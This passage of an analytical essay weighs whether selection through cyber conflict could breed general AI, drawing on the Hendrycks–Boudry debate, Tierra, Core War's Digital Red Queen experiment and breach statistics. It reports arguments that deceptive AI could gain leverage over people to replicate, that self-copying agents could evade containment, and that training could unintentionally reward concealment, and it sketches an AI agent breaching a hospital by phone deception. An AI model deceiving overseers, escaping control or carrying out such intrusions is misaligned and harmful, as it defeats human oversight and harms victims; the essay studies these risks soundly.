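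Having many variants speeds up adaptation less than one might expect, even when the target is right. In the same model's most favourable case, the gain in speed grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 variants to 10,000 only doubles the gain. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

An attacker who wanted to save money would probably keep one model on a private server and have all 10,000 scripts call it. Blind selection would then have no population of models to act on. The attacker would decide when to retrain the model and which of the records sent back by the scripts to use. The laboratory does the same on a larger scale, and cyber conflict seems more likely to improve a model this way than through 10,000 separate retraining runs.

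### Who does the selecting

The main published dispute about evolving AI is over how much this kind of control matters. Hendrycks holds that competition already selects among AI systems. He argues that Lewontin's conditions hold because many systems exist, they differ in how well they do, and people keep and copy the features of the successful ones. He sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because he considers it of little theoretical importance in biology.

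Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions for selection hold, but they think the kind of AI that results depends on whether selection is blind or controlled by people. Animals count as domesticated when people control their reproduction, and breeders have made many dogs obedient by not breeding aggressive ones. Developers can likewise discard models that deceive or disobey. In their view, Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that only follow for blind selection. They don't claim that breeding is safe. AI systems that an army selects for lethality are still domesticated in their sense, and a government that breeds hacking agents would be doing much the same.

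Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whom Boudry quotes at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, object that this picture assumes a central breeder. Anyone can easily copy and modify open-weight models and agent templates, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which systems spread. Even if the original developer selects for docility, adversaries may later select for offensive capability. Any imperfect containment also favours systems that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

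Boudry answers that selection by many people is still deliberate breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners each chose what to breed, and nobody would call the result blind selection. Similarly, a criminal who selects agents for attack gets the trait they wanted. Boudry largely accepts the point about containment. He thinks AI systems will probably begin to reproduce outside human control at some point, and that they would then be very hard to eliminate. But he expects a long arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between malware and antivirus software.

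Boudry seems right about the many breeders, but the distinction matters less for premise 2 than for whether AI becomes selfish. A hacker who tries 50 agents and keeps the best one retains the improvement at least as reliably as a population of worms would. Selection by adversaries therefore supports the premise if people do the breeding, but gives little support to the version without breeders. The antibiotic argument does support blind selection, because defenders delete programs whether or not anyone is breeding them. However, it implies only that programs would get better at evading deletion. In the example of the 10,000 scripts, the evasive tricks would accumulate in the scripts, and the model would not change.

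Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also expect selection to increase cognitive capacity. That is plausible when developers choose which models to build on, since customers pay for more capable ones. It is much less certain when nobody is choosing, and the market that rewarded silent calculators shows how selection can reduce cognitive capacity instead.

The argument continued in July 2026. Müller and colleagues wrote that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They added that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. In his view, a model that produces deceptive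 text isn't deceiving anyone in the biological sense, because successful deception doesn't affect how many copies of the model there will be. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

That last argument holds when a developer ignores what its model did after release, but it is weaker when developers train on the results. OpenAI's training, for example, unintentionally rewarded its research model for improvised messages. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a similar process, in which breeders change a trait without meaning to. People can therefore control every copy of a model without controlling which traits it accumulates. Cyber training could produce skills in coordination or concealment this way, which could affect the form a more general system would take.

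### What malware has done so far

Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to AI that reproduces without supervision, so their history deserves some weight. In 2008, when malware mostly changed only its appearance, Iliopoulos, Adami and Ször described in *Darwin inside the machines* how it might evolve new behaviours by drawing on the functions that operating systems offer to any program. Security software would remove the variants that behaved suspiciously, so the survivors would come to resemble legitimate software, and detection based on behaviour would quickly become ineffective.

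Behaviour-based detection is still standard in 2026, and there is no well-documented case of malware evolving like this outside a laboratory. Programs have evolved new strategies in simulations such as Tierra, but people kept those simulations isolated.

Malware has changed a great deal since 2008, mainly because people rewrote it. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details and later became a service for delivering other criminals' malware. Mirai took over internet-connected cameras and routers. In 2016 Mirai's author published its source code, and other people produced many variants with additional exploits. These descendants arguably meet all of Lewontin's conditions, but programmers supplied the variation and decided what to release, as the many breeders do in Boudry's account.

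Language models allow malware to change without its author's help. In November 2025 Google's security researchers described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. The researchers considered it unfinished and saw no sign that it could break into a network. Like malware in 2008, it was designed to change its appearance, and it relied on a hosted model that Google could cut off.

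All the ingredients of blind selection have therefore appeared in some form. Agents have copied themselves by exploiting vulnerabilities, and programs can use a model to alter their code. No one has reported a population outside a laboratory that did both for many generations while defenders tried to remove it. If one appeared, researchers would learn the most by testing whether later generations could do anything the original model couldn't.

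### Ransomware that pays people to improve it

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) imagine ransomware that pays people to improve it. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files and demands money to release them. For example, such a program might collect $50,000 in cryptocurrency and pay a programmer $20,000 of it to add a new exploit. Versions that earn more can buy more improvements and infect more machines.

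This counts as evolution under Lewontin's conditions because the versions differ, their earnings affect how many copies they leave, and the copies inherit the purchased code. If no person controls the money or the copying, the selection is also blind, even though a skilled designer produced each change.

When a program pays a programmer to improve its code, the new ability comes from the programmer, who has knowledge that the program lacks and can add in a week a function that random changes might never find. The program could instead spend the money on access to a better hosted model. Either way it gets around the limits of its own code, but only by buying abilities that people or AI companies already have.

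If ransomware hired programmers to rewrite its code, the arrangement probably wouldn't last long unless the ransomware could check their work. A programmer who can rewrite the code can also redirect the payments, and a program that can't analyze its own code has no way to detect the change. The programmer would then own an ordinary criminal business. But ransomware that could check the work reliably would have much less need to hire anyone.

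## Experiments with programs that compete

Researchers have watched small programs evolve on simulated computers since the early 1990s. These experiments come closest to a direct test of the blind-selection version of the claim. In a closed simulation, a researcher can make sure that the programs keep competing and that the successful ones leave copies. The open questions are how much the programs improve and what they get better at.

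### Core War

The oldest of these worlds is the game Core War, whose rules D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney published in 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, in a simple language called Redcode. A simulator puts two or more warriors at random positions in a shared circular block of memory, called the core, which typically has 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. It then runs the warriors in turn, one instruction at a time.

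Any warrior can overwrite any cell in the core, including its own code. The usual attack is to write a DAT instruction into a cell that an opponent is about to run, because a process that runs a DAT stops. A warrior begins with one process but can start more, and it loses only when all of them have stopped. The last warrior running wins. In the version that *CodeClash* (2025) uses to test language models as programmers, a round is a draw if it reaches a set number of cycles without an elimination.

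Three strategies are common. A bomber scatters DAT instructions through the core without locating its opponent. A replicator copies itself to many places, so losing one copy hardly matters. A scanner searches for the opponent and attacks what it finds. Every warrior has to attack and survive at the same time. The game has no secrets to steal or employees to fool, so it is a very simplified model of cyber conflict, but battles take little computing and warriors can't affect real machines.

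### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted programs to evolve without anyone scoring them. He thought Core War programs and computer viruses could copy themselves but not evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. As Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, some versions of Redcode have only ten operations, but each instruction contains numbers and addressing options, which makes about 10¹¹ possible instructions. Ray's virtual computer, Tierra, has only 32 possible instructions, and its jumps go to the nearest matching pattern of code instead of an exact address, so a mutated program is much more likely to still run.

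Ray also used a virtual computer for safety. If programs evolved in real machine code, they might turn into worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing.

He began each run with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, in a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The system introduced random errors, and once the memory was 80% full, it deleted programs, starting roughly with the oldest and most error-prone. Programs could read and run each other's code but couldn't overwrite it.

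The first parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions of computing. Changing one bit could make a program miscalculate its own length as 45 instructions and leave the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine, and because they were short, they were quick to copy. Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted these parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that got past the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" evolved later. They took over any parasite that ran their code and made it copy them instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. The hyper-parasites' descendants came to depend on similar neighbours to reproduce, and cheats of 27 instructions evolved to exploit that dependence. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions.

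Tierra is therefore good evidence that blind selection can sustain an arms race for a while and retain the results. Conflict also preserved variety. When Ray turned mutation off and started with 20 sizes of program, only 8 sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite at the start, 16 sizes were left, including the parasite.

Apart from exploiting each other, the programs mainly got better at copying themselves. In runs that favoured small programs, the shortest program to evolve had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps to reproduce, against 839 for the ancestor. In another run, a program evolved that copied three instructions before checking whether it had finished, instead of checking after each one, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. But in the runs that favoured small programs, the programs stopped shrinking at different lengths, such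 as 22, 27 and 30 instructions, even when Ray let the runs continue much longer.

### Whether complexity kept growing

When Ray stopped favouring short programs, they often grew to several hundred instructions. A long program isn't necessarily a complex one, though, so Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured how much of the code mattered. The measure is

*C* = ℓ − log₃₂ ω,

where ℓ is a program's length and ω is the number of programs of that length that behave in the same way. Suppose that 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything at all without affecting its behaviour. There are then 32²⁰ equivalent programs, so the complexity is 80 − 20 = 60 instructions.

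Over a run of six billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but the additional length was mostly junk, and Standish found no sign of an increase in complexity. The ancestor scored about 70 for complexity, while a 397-instruction descendant from roughly halfway through the run scored about 34.

A penalty on length might have prevented the junk, but it could also have prevented useful additions. Standish later tried a range of mild penalties in a pilot study, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*. With no penalty, one program would grow until it filled more than half the memory and could no longer reproduce. The best setting produced a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor within the first 50 million steps. But after about 4.1 billion steps, only simple programs appeared, though the run continued to ten billion.

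Ray came to a similar view of the original system, Tierra. He says in *Evolution of Complexity* that it always ends in "permanent evolutionary stasis" after a long period of rich adaptation. The usual explanation, which Standish reports, is that programs quickly exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. Some evidence for this comes from Avida, a similar system, where complexity did increase once researchers set the programs a series of arithmetic tasks and rewarded success with computing time.

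The Avida result counts against the blind-selection version of the claim. In Tierra, conflict alone produced parasites, resistance and cheating, but nothing in Tierra rewarded arithmetic. Programs in Avida evolved it because people chose the tasks and the rewards. Perhaps a richer environment could have the same effect without anyone choosing them, and the internet is much richer than Tierra's 60,000 cells of memory.

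Tierra was also tiny. Its ancestor contained 400 bits of information (80 instructions of 5 bits each), and the 60-gigabyte language model in the earlier example contains over a billion times as much. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray thought that digital evolution hadn't yet had enough time or space, but that computers might also be a poorer medium for evolution than organic chemistry. The stasis in Tierra shows that an arms race doesn't guarantee growing complexity, but it's much weaker evidence about what would happen in a world billions of times larger.

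### Tierra on a network

Ray's next experiment ran Tierra on a network of real computers, still inside virtual machines. Tierra ran in the background and went to sleep whenever someone was using the computer, so a program that moved to a sleeping machine died. In one set of measurements covering 148 machines, the machine was asleep in about 37% of the measurements, and speed varied a lot among the rest. Programs should therefore have benefited from choosing their destinations well.

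The ancestor had two kinds of "cell", Ray's term for threads that ran different parts of the code. Two cells copied the program and eight gathered data about other machines to decide where to send the offspring. Ray hoped that evolution would preserve this division of labour and then add more kinds of cell.

Ray (1997) described the first results of his network experiment as negative, because simple programs that spread at random did better than those that used code for sensing the network. He suggested that the machines' speeds might be too erratic to predict. In October 1997, however, he found bugs that had kept the programs from sensing about 90% of the network. Ray (1998) examined a typical descendant from the faulty runs in detail and found that it had lost its sensing code and used only 125 of its 4,352 bytes.

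After Ray fixed the bugs, the sensing code persisted indefinitely. Ray found that the programs evolved many different rules for choosing a machine, and that some genes duplicated, with each copy gradually specialising in one kind of cell. A later analysis in *Evolution of Complexity* found that the sensing cells had split into two kinds, making three kinds of cell in total. This increase in complexity was small for several years of work, and Ray had written the original sensing code himself.

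The bugs made the experiment more informative. The programs started with a complicated ability, and selection kept it only when it was useful. This is further evidence against a "capability ratchet".

Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, came close to the claim about general AI when he wrote that evolving programs presumably had the potential to reach a complexity that could lead to intelligent beings. A few years later, in *Evolution of Complexity*, he still thought the idea deserved a serious effort, but he called the record of digital evolution very limited and saw no evidence of how close it could come to evolution in nature.

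### Digital Red Queen

Tierra made random changes less destructive by using a special programming language. Another solution is to have a language model suggest changes that are more likely to work. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried this in Core War in *Digital Red Queen*. The paper is named after Red Queen dynamics, in which competitors must keep adapting just to hold their position against opponents that adapt too. Other researchers had evolved warriors before, but most of their methods worked only in small cores.

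The method starts with one warrior, *w*₀. Each round then looks for the warrior with the highest expected fitness in a battle against all the earlier champions:

*w*ₜ = arg max E[Fitness(*w*; {*w*₀, …, *w*ₜ₋₁})]

The expectation E is over random starting positions, and the researchers estimated it by averaging 20 battles. The winner of the search becomes the champion of round *t*, joins the opponents for the next round, and never changes after that.

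The fitness rule rewards a warrior for surviving and for eliminating others early. In a battle between *N* warriors over *T* steps, *N* units of fitness are available, *N*/*T* at each step, and the warriors still running share each step's amount equally. Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and one is eliminated after 20,000. Each has earned 0.25 by then. The survivor gets the remaining 1.5, so the final scores are 1.75 and 0.25. If both survive to the end, they get 1 each.

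Within a round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) mutates the warriors. It receives a short Redcode manual, an existing warrior, and instructions to change the warrior in ways that might improve it. The model doesn't see the battle results. The simulator runs each new warrior, and the search algorithm keeps or discards it.

That algorithm, MAP-Elites, preserves variety by sorting warriors into a grid according to how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. Each cell holds the fittest warrior found so far for that combination. The algorithm picks a warrior from the grid at random, has the model alter it, tests the result, and stores it if its cell is empty or holds a less fit warrior. A mediocre bomber can therefore survive even if replicators are doing much better, and a later change may improve it. When the researchers used a single cell instead of a grid, fitness fell,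 especially in later rounds.

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran one round against each of 294 warriors written by people. A warrior that the model wrote in a single attempt beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average, and eight attempts together beat 22.1%. After 1,000 iterations of search against each opponent, the evolved warriors together beat 89.1% and beat or tied 96.3%. The comparison is a bit unfair because the search had far more attempts, but it does show that selection produced much better results with the same model.

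The 96.3% figure is the share of human-designed warriors that at least one evolved warrior beat or tied. On average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them. The collective figure is much higher because most evolved warriors were specialists, adapted to the opponent they had trained against, and different specialists succeeded against different opponents.

The second experiment ran the method for many rounds, starting from each of 96 human-written warriors. The researchers tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors and measured the fraction that each beat or tied. On average across the 96 runs, this fraction rose over the rounds, so training against a changing series of opponents made warriors better against opponents they had not trained against. One of the better champions, chosen by the researchers as an example, beat 80.1% of the human-written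 warriors and beat or tied 84.5%.

The improvement slowed roughly logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of the number of rounds added about the same amount. For example, if going from round 2 to round 4 added five percentage points, adding another five would take until round 8. Part of the slowdown probably comes from the method. Each new champion is a smaller share of the list of opponents than the one before, so the task changes less each round.

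### Cycling and the value of old opponents

Core War players know the problem of cycling well and compare the three common strategies to rock, paper and scissors. Roughly, replicators beat bombers because they make copies faster than the bombs destroy them. Scanners beat replicators because the copies are easy to find, and bombers beat scanners because they do damage while the scanner is still searching.

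Suppose each round trains a new warrior only against the latest champion. If the champion is a bomber, the search finds a replicator. The next round finds a scanner, and the third finds a bomber again. Each new champion beats the one before it, which looks like steady progress, but after three rounds the search has only returned to the type of warrior it started with.

Suppose a hybrid warrior is also possible, and that it scores slightly higher than each of the other three when it fights them. The table gives invented fitness scores for each match, with 1.75 for a win and 0.25 for a loss, as in the earlier example.

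| Candidate | Against the bomber | Against the replicator | Against the scanner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Replicator | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Scanner | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Hybrid | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the bomber is the only opponent, the replicator wins the round with a score of 1.75 and the search discards the hybrid. If all three past champions are opponents, the hybrid wins with an average score of 1.2. Digital Red Queen puts all the champions into one battle instead of averaging separate matches, but the reasoning is similar. Including old opponents helps because a warrior can no longer gain by giving up its defence against a strategy that is currently uncommon.

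Kumar and colleagues counted every set of three champions that formed a cycle. Training against the full history of up to ten champions, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of cycles by 77%. The search also produced hybrids, including one that combined replicating with bombing.

Training against old opponents can only work if some program does reasonably well against all of them. Without the hybrid in the table, every candidate would average 1, and this training wouldn't produce a better one. Training against old opponents may also matter less for overall progress than the fall in cycling suggests, since success against human-written warriors rose over the rounds even when the only opponent was the latest champion. But every run started each round with all the earlier champions in the grid, so even the runs with only one opponent had old programs to build on.

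A developer who trains attacking and defending agents can easily copy this method by saving old versions of both. In blind selection, nobody saves them. A worm faces only the defences that exist at the time, and if one disappears for long enough, the worm may lose its ability to get past it. Outdated software on the internet preserves some old opponents by accident, but beating them takes little skill.

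*Digital Red Queen*, a summary for general readers by Sakana AI, the Japanese company that did the research with MIT, suggests that future experiments could let many agents evolve at the same time. This would be more like real cyber conflict. It would also be a harder test, because the opponents would no longer stay fixed during the search for a way to beat them.

### What became more general

The paper describes its warriors as increasingly "general", meaning only that they beat or tied more human-written warriors in Core War. This robustness within the contest is a useful result for anyone building defences, but no warrior learned to do anything outside Core War. Each was a program of at most 100 instructions in a language that exists only for the game.

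Warriors that started many processes tended to do best, since an opponent has to stop all of them. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed different. This convergence was weak and only visible across many runs, but it suggests that Core War has a fairly small number of good all-round strategies. If so, more rounds would mostly bring warriors closer to those strategies, much as many animals have separately evolved hard shells.

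The language model that wrote the warriors did not change during any run. Selection changed only the warriors, just as it changed only the scripts in the earlier example of an agent with 10,000 copies. Self-play that updates the model is a different kind of experiment.

In preliminary trials, larger models did not produce significantly better warriors. This is weak evidence, because such trials can easily miss a moderate difference. But the claim that conflict leads to general AI depends on contests in which broader ability wins, and here a more capable designer had no clear advantage. Short Redcode programs may leave little room for such an advantage.

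In *Import AI 440*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark draws a much larger conclusion from the experiment. He expects millions of AI agents to compete in cybersecurity, economics and other fields, and he expects this pressure to improve AI systems broadly, along with the software around them. A warrior in the core is a few dozen simple instructions, which a language model writes and alters only between battles. Clark mistakenly describes each warrior as calling a language model, which would make the warriors AI agents themselves. The experiment therefore supports Clark's prediction about the software around a model much better than his prediction about the model itself.

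## Whether winning a cyber conflict takes general ability

Core War leaves out most of what an attacker meets on a real network, so real cyber conflict could reward much broader ability. Whether it does is the first half of premise 3, that the capability gained is general.

### The case for breadth

Suppose an agent sets out to steal patient records from a hospital. It finds a billing system from 2009 that it has never seen, learns from the manual where the system stores passwords, and writes a small program to extract them. Logging in also requires a code from a doctor's phone, so the agent calls the help desk, pretends to be a doctor who has lost her phone, and talks the staff into resetting the code. It then has to work out which of two million files are worth stealing and copy them slowly enough that nobody notices.

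A program that had only memorised the steps of an attack on one hospital would probably fail at the next, which has different software and staff. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers have mostly used generic methods because tailoring an attack to each victim cost too much. An AI agent could read the documents, images and recordings on a compromised machine and decide which were most valuable. They also think the main cyber risk from AI comes from general-purpose reasoning and programming. If so, filtering exploits out of a model's training data wouldn't stop it from hacking, because it could still work out an attack by reasoning about the target system.

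Some operations also take patience. In the espionage cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025, the intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

The best argument that winning takes general ability is probably that opponents change. A program that relies on one trick fails once defenders learn to block that trick, but the ability to understand unfamiliar systems remains useful. Over many rounds, selection should therefore favour programs with that ability.

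Defenders may need even broader abilities than attackers. If an intruder logs in with a real accountant's password and uses only the accounting software, no single action looks suspicious. A defending agent would have to know something about the business to see that this accountant has no reason to download the payroll of every subsidiary.

A system that could do all this would be useful for much office work, but it could still fall short of general AI. Recognising a valuable contract is easier than drafting one, and nothing in the hospital burglary resembles running a chemistry experiment. A more serious problem is that the argument only shows that general ability would help. Selection would produce general ability only if general ability outperformed the alternatives for the same resources.

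### How breaches begin

Alternatives to general ability currently work very well. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from the year to autumn 2025. Of those not caused by accidents or insider misuse, 31% began with an exploited vulnerability, 16% with phishing (messages that trick people into giving access), 13% with the abuse of login details, and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story.

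Exploiting a vulnerability often means running someone else's published code against a machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the prominence of exploits mainly to slow patching and notes that the data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. An attacker who couldn't find new exploits would therefore still have plenty of targets for a month-old one.

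Attackers who use AI mostly use it for familiar methods too. According to Verizon, most of the malware and tools they developed with its help used well-known techniques, and a median of 55 existing pieces of malware already did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known example. However, the median attacker sought AI help with 15 different techniques, so these attackers had some use for breadth.

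Mandiant's cases are better evidence for skill. The three vulnerabilities its investigators encountered most often in 2025 were zero-days, which attackers were using before the vendor had released a patch. Somebody had to find these flaws, which were in widely used business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft.

But a flaw only has to be found once. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) says that at least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch came out, and that six more did afterwards. If finding such a flaw cost $50,000 and opened 1,000 servers, the search would add only $50 to each break-in's cost, and groups that copied the method later wouldn't pay even that. A few skilled discoverers can therefore supply methods to many attackers who couldn't have found the flaws themselves.

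These statistics are limited as evidence about automated conflict because they describe attacks in which people made most of the decisions, and they record only how an intruder got in, which may have been the easiest part. The pattern also depends on the target. Across Mandiant's investigations, 32% of intrusions with a known starting point began with an exploit, but SecurityWeek reports that the figure for cloud services was only 6%. The most common starting point there, at 23%, was voice phishing, in which the attacker deceives someone by phone. An agent that could only exploit software flaws would miss most opportunities to break into cloud services, but an attacker could also buy a separate tool for each kind of target.

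### A budget of $1,000

Zhuo and colleagues themselves give the main reason to doubt that attackers need much ability. They imagine a criminal who cares only about total income, not which victims pay. This criminal can accept a very low success rate if attempts are cheap, so AI agents "do not need to be expert hackers to be effective attackers".

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) suggests how cheap an attempt could become. It describes a prototype in which a language model writes and directs a ransomware attack, with a complete run costing about $0.70 in GPT-5 fees. Verizon found that 31% of ransomware victims paid, and that the median payment was about $140,000. If 31% of successful attacks brought in that much, each success would be worth about $43,000 on average, and one success in 62,000 runs would cover the model's fees. The attacker would have other costs, such as getting into the victim's network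 and laundering the money, so the true break-even success rate is much higher, though it could still be very low.

Whether skill is worth paying for can depend on how strong the defences are. Suppose an attacker has $1,000 and can choose between a crude attack that costs $1 a target and a skilled one that costs $1,000 a target. The crude attack succeeds 0.1% of the time against weak defences and 0.01% against strong ones. The skilled attack succeeds half the time against either.

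| Attack | Targets for $1,000 | Success rate | Expected breaches | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude, weak defence | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $1,000 |
| Crude, strong defence | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | $10,000 |
| Skilled, either defence | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | $2,000 |

Against weak defences, the crude attack is twice as good, though it fails 999 times out of 1,000. Against strong defences, the skilled attack is five times as good. In general, skill pays when

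*p*ₛ/*c*ₛ > *p*ᵣ/*c*ᵣ,

where *p* is the chance of success, *c* is the cost per target, and the subscripts stand for skilled and crude.

In this example, strong defence creates the demand for skill. The skilled attack would still be the better choice even if better defences cut its success rate from 50% to just above 10%. But if most organisations leave known holes open for six weeks, attackers have little reason to pay for anything better than the cheap attack. The same arithmetic would apply to blind selection, because a lineage of cheap programs that breaks into more machines per dollar also leaves more copies.

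The demand also depends on what a breach is worth. When defences improve, the skilled attack remains profitable if the average victim yields $5,000, but at $1,500 neither attack is profitable and the attacker gives up. Better defence could therefore end a contest over low-value targets without making anyone more capable.

An intelligence service that wants one particular secret can't switch to easier targets, so it would choose an attack with a 50% chance of success over one with a 0.1% chance, even at a thousand times the price. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also models such attackers separately. In its models, AI increases the number of attacks overall but reduces the number by the most capable espionage groups with the best AI. Pressure towards greater ability probably comes mainly from these few expensive operations.

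Skilled attacks could also become worthwhile because they get cheaper. If one cost $100 a target instead of $1,000, the attacker could try ten targets for the same money and expect five breaches, which beats the crude attack even when defences are weak. But the price would most likely have fallen because AI companies built better models for other customers, so attackers would be using an improvement that cyber conflict hadn't caused.

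### When defence improved

Phishing is a real example of defence raising the demand for skill. Email phishing started 22% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2022. By 2025, its share had fallen to 6%, and that of voice phishing had risen to 11%. Kutscher links the change to better automated controls, which can filter a fraudulent email but can't easily interrupt a phone call. One group called help desks, pretended to be employees, and asked staff to reset passwords and login codes, much like the agent in the hospital example. Mandiant redefined its phishing categories in 2025, so some of the apparent shift may come from the new definitions, but the overall direction is plausible.

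A live call takes more ability than a mass email. The caller has to answer unexpected questions, sound like a hurried colleague, and notice when the other person grows suspicious. These skills are useful well beyond hacking, so live calls are some of the better evidence that conflict can favour general ability. But most help-desk calls are probably quite similar, so a system with a good voice and a few hundred practised conversations might do nearly as well as a person who could talk about anything.

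### Several specialists or one general system

Even if strong defence creates a demand for skill, a single general system may not be the cheapest way to meet it. Suppose the attacker in the example could also buy a kit of four narrow tools for finding flaws, making phone calls, moving through a network and locating valuable files. The kit costs $400 a target and succeeds 40% of the time, so each breach costs $1,000 on average, half as much as with the skilled attack. A general agent with a 50% success rate would have to cost less than $500 a target to make breaches cheaper than the kit does.

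Criminals already divide their work this way. One group gets into a network and passes the access to another, which installs the ransomware. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's tools in advance. In 30% of the ransomware cases, the attack started from access that another group had already gained. This division of work shows that an operation can require many skills without any one participant having them all. It doesn't prove that narrow programs would be good enough, because the participants are people, who each have general ability.

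Specialised models can also outperform general ones. Zhuo and colleagues cite VulnLLM-R, a model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities by reasoning about how a program behaves, which did better than general reasoning models at that task. The comparison covers only one task, and a newer general model could easily reverse the result.

A kit of separate tools can fail because each tool needs its input in a form it can process, and a defence that none of the tools' makers anticipated can stop the whole operation. The kit also needs a coordinator to choose the next tool, and general ability may matter most there. But many attacks follow a standard sequence that an ordinary script could manage. A general coordinator would be worth using mainly on unusual networks, where a human operator is also most likely to be watching.

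### Arms races in nature

Much of the support for the argument that conflict leads to intelligence comes from biology, where species have been adapting to each other for billions of years. McElreath (2018) starts *Sizing up human brain evolution* with the fact that "most organisms are brainless but thriving", which is awkward for that argument. Brains use a lot of energy, and an animal that can survive with a smaller brain can use the energy it saves to grow or reproduce.

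Leigh Van Valen's *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), the source of the term "Red Queen" in biology, is about survival, not intelligence. Van Valen studied how long groups such as genera and families last in the fossil record. He concluded that, within a given kind of organism, old groups were about as likely to go extinct in the next million years as young ones. If adaptations steadily added up to a general advantage, old groups should have become safer. He argued that a species' own improvements are cancelled out because its competitors, predators and parasites keep improving too. Later researchers have disputed how constant the risk is, but his result is still a reason not to assume that a long contest produces lasting progress.

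In *Arms Races Between and Within Species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs were more optimistic about progress. They argued that such races can produce real improvement in the traits that decide the contest, such as running speed in foxes and rabbits. They added that one side may face stronger pressure than the other. Selection for speed should be stronger in rabbits, because a rabbit dies if it loses a chase and the fox only misses a meal. Between cuckoos and their hosts, the pressure should be stronger on the cuckoos, because every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled a host, whereas many host birds never encounter a cuckoo.

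Both asymmetries have counterparts in cyber conflict. Defenders have less room for error than attackers, which puts more pressure on them. But a typical dentist's office may never encounter a skilled attacker, so it has little reason to prepare for one. In either case, the race improves whichever trait decides who wins. Intelligence would increase only if it were that trait and gave more advantage for the resources it required than speed, armour or large numbers of offspring.

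### Predators, prey and brain size

The closest biological precedent for the claim comes from Harry Jerison's *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973). Jerison used casts of fossil skulls to estimate the brain sizes of extinct carnivores and the hoofed animals that many of them hunted. He concluded that relative brain size had increased in both groups over tens of millions of years, with the carnivores staying ahead. *Ever Since Darwin, 6* (2008), a blog's summary of an essay by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, calls this kind of process a positive feedback loop, in which larger brains on each side create pressure for larger brains on the other.

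Jerison's measure compares an animal's brain with what one would expect for a mammal of its size:

EQ = *E*/(0.12 *P*^⅔),

where *E* is brain mass and *P* is body mass, both in grams. A person with a 1,350-gram brain and a 65-kilogram body has an EQ of about 7. With fossils, researchers also have to estimate the body mass. If they put it at half the true value, the EQ comes out about 59% too high (2^⅔ ≈ 1.59), which could easily create or hide a gap between predators and prey.

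In *Evolution of Brain Size in Carnivores and Ungulates* (1978), Leonard Radinsky re-examined the evidence and rejected the central part of the pattern, finding that carnivores had no consistent lead in brain size over the ungulates of their time. If he was right, brain size may still have increased in both groups, but the evidence for an arms race is weak, because each group could have evolved larger brains for separate reasons.

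Later work supports the increase in brain size more than Jerison's explanation for it. Martin's review of fossils confirms that average brain size rose in primates, whales and carnivores over the same era, so a race between carnivores and ungulates can't be the whole cause. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) compared several explanations among living species and found that ecological factors, particularly home range size, influence brain size in carnivores. This is only a partial alternative to Jerison's account, because a carnivore's range depends partly on the prey it hunts.

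If Jerison was right about all of it, the race between predators and prey ran for tens of millions of years, both sides gained, and it produced wolves and deer. Wolves are capable animals, but their abilities are mostly ones that suit the way wolves live.

### Conflict and the human brain

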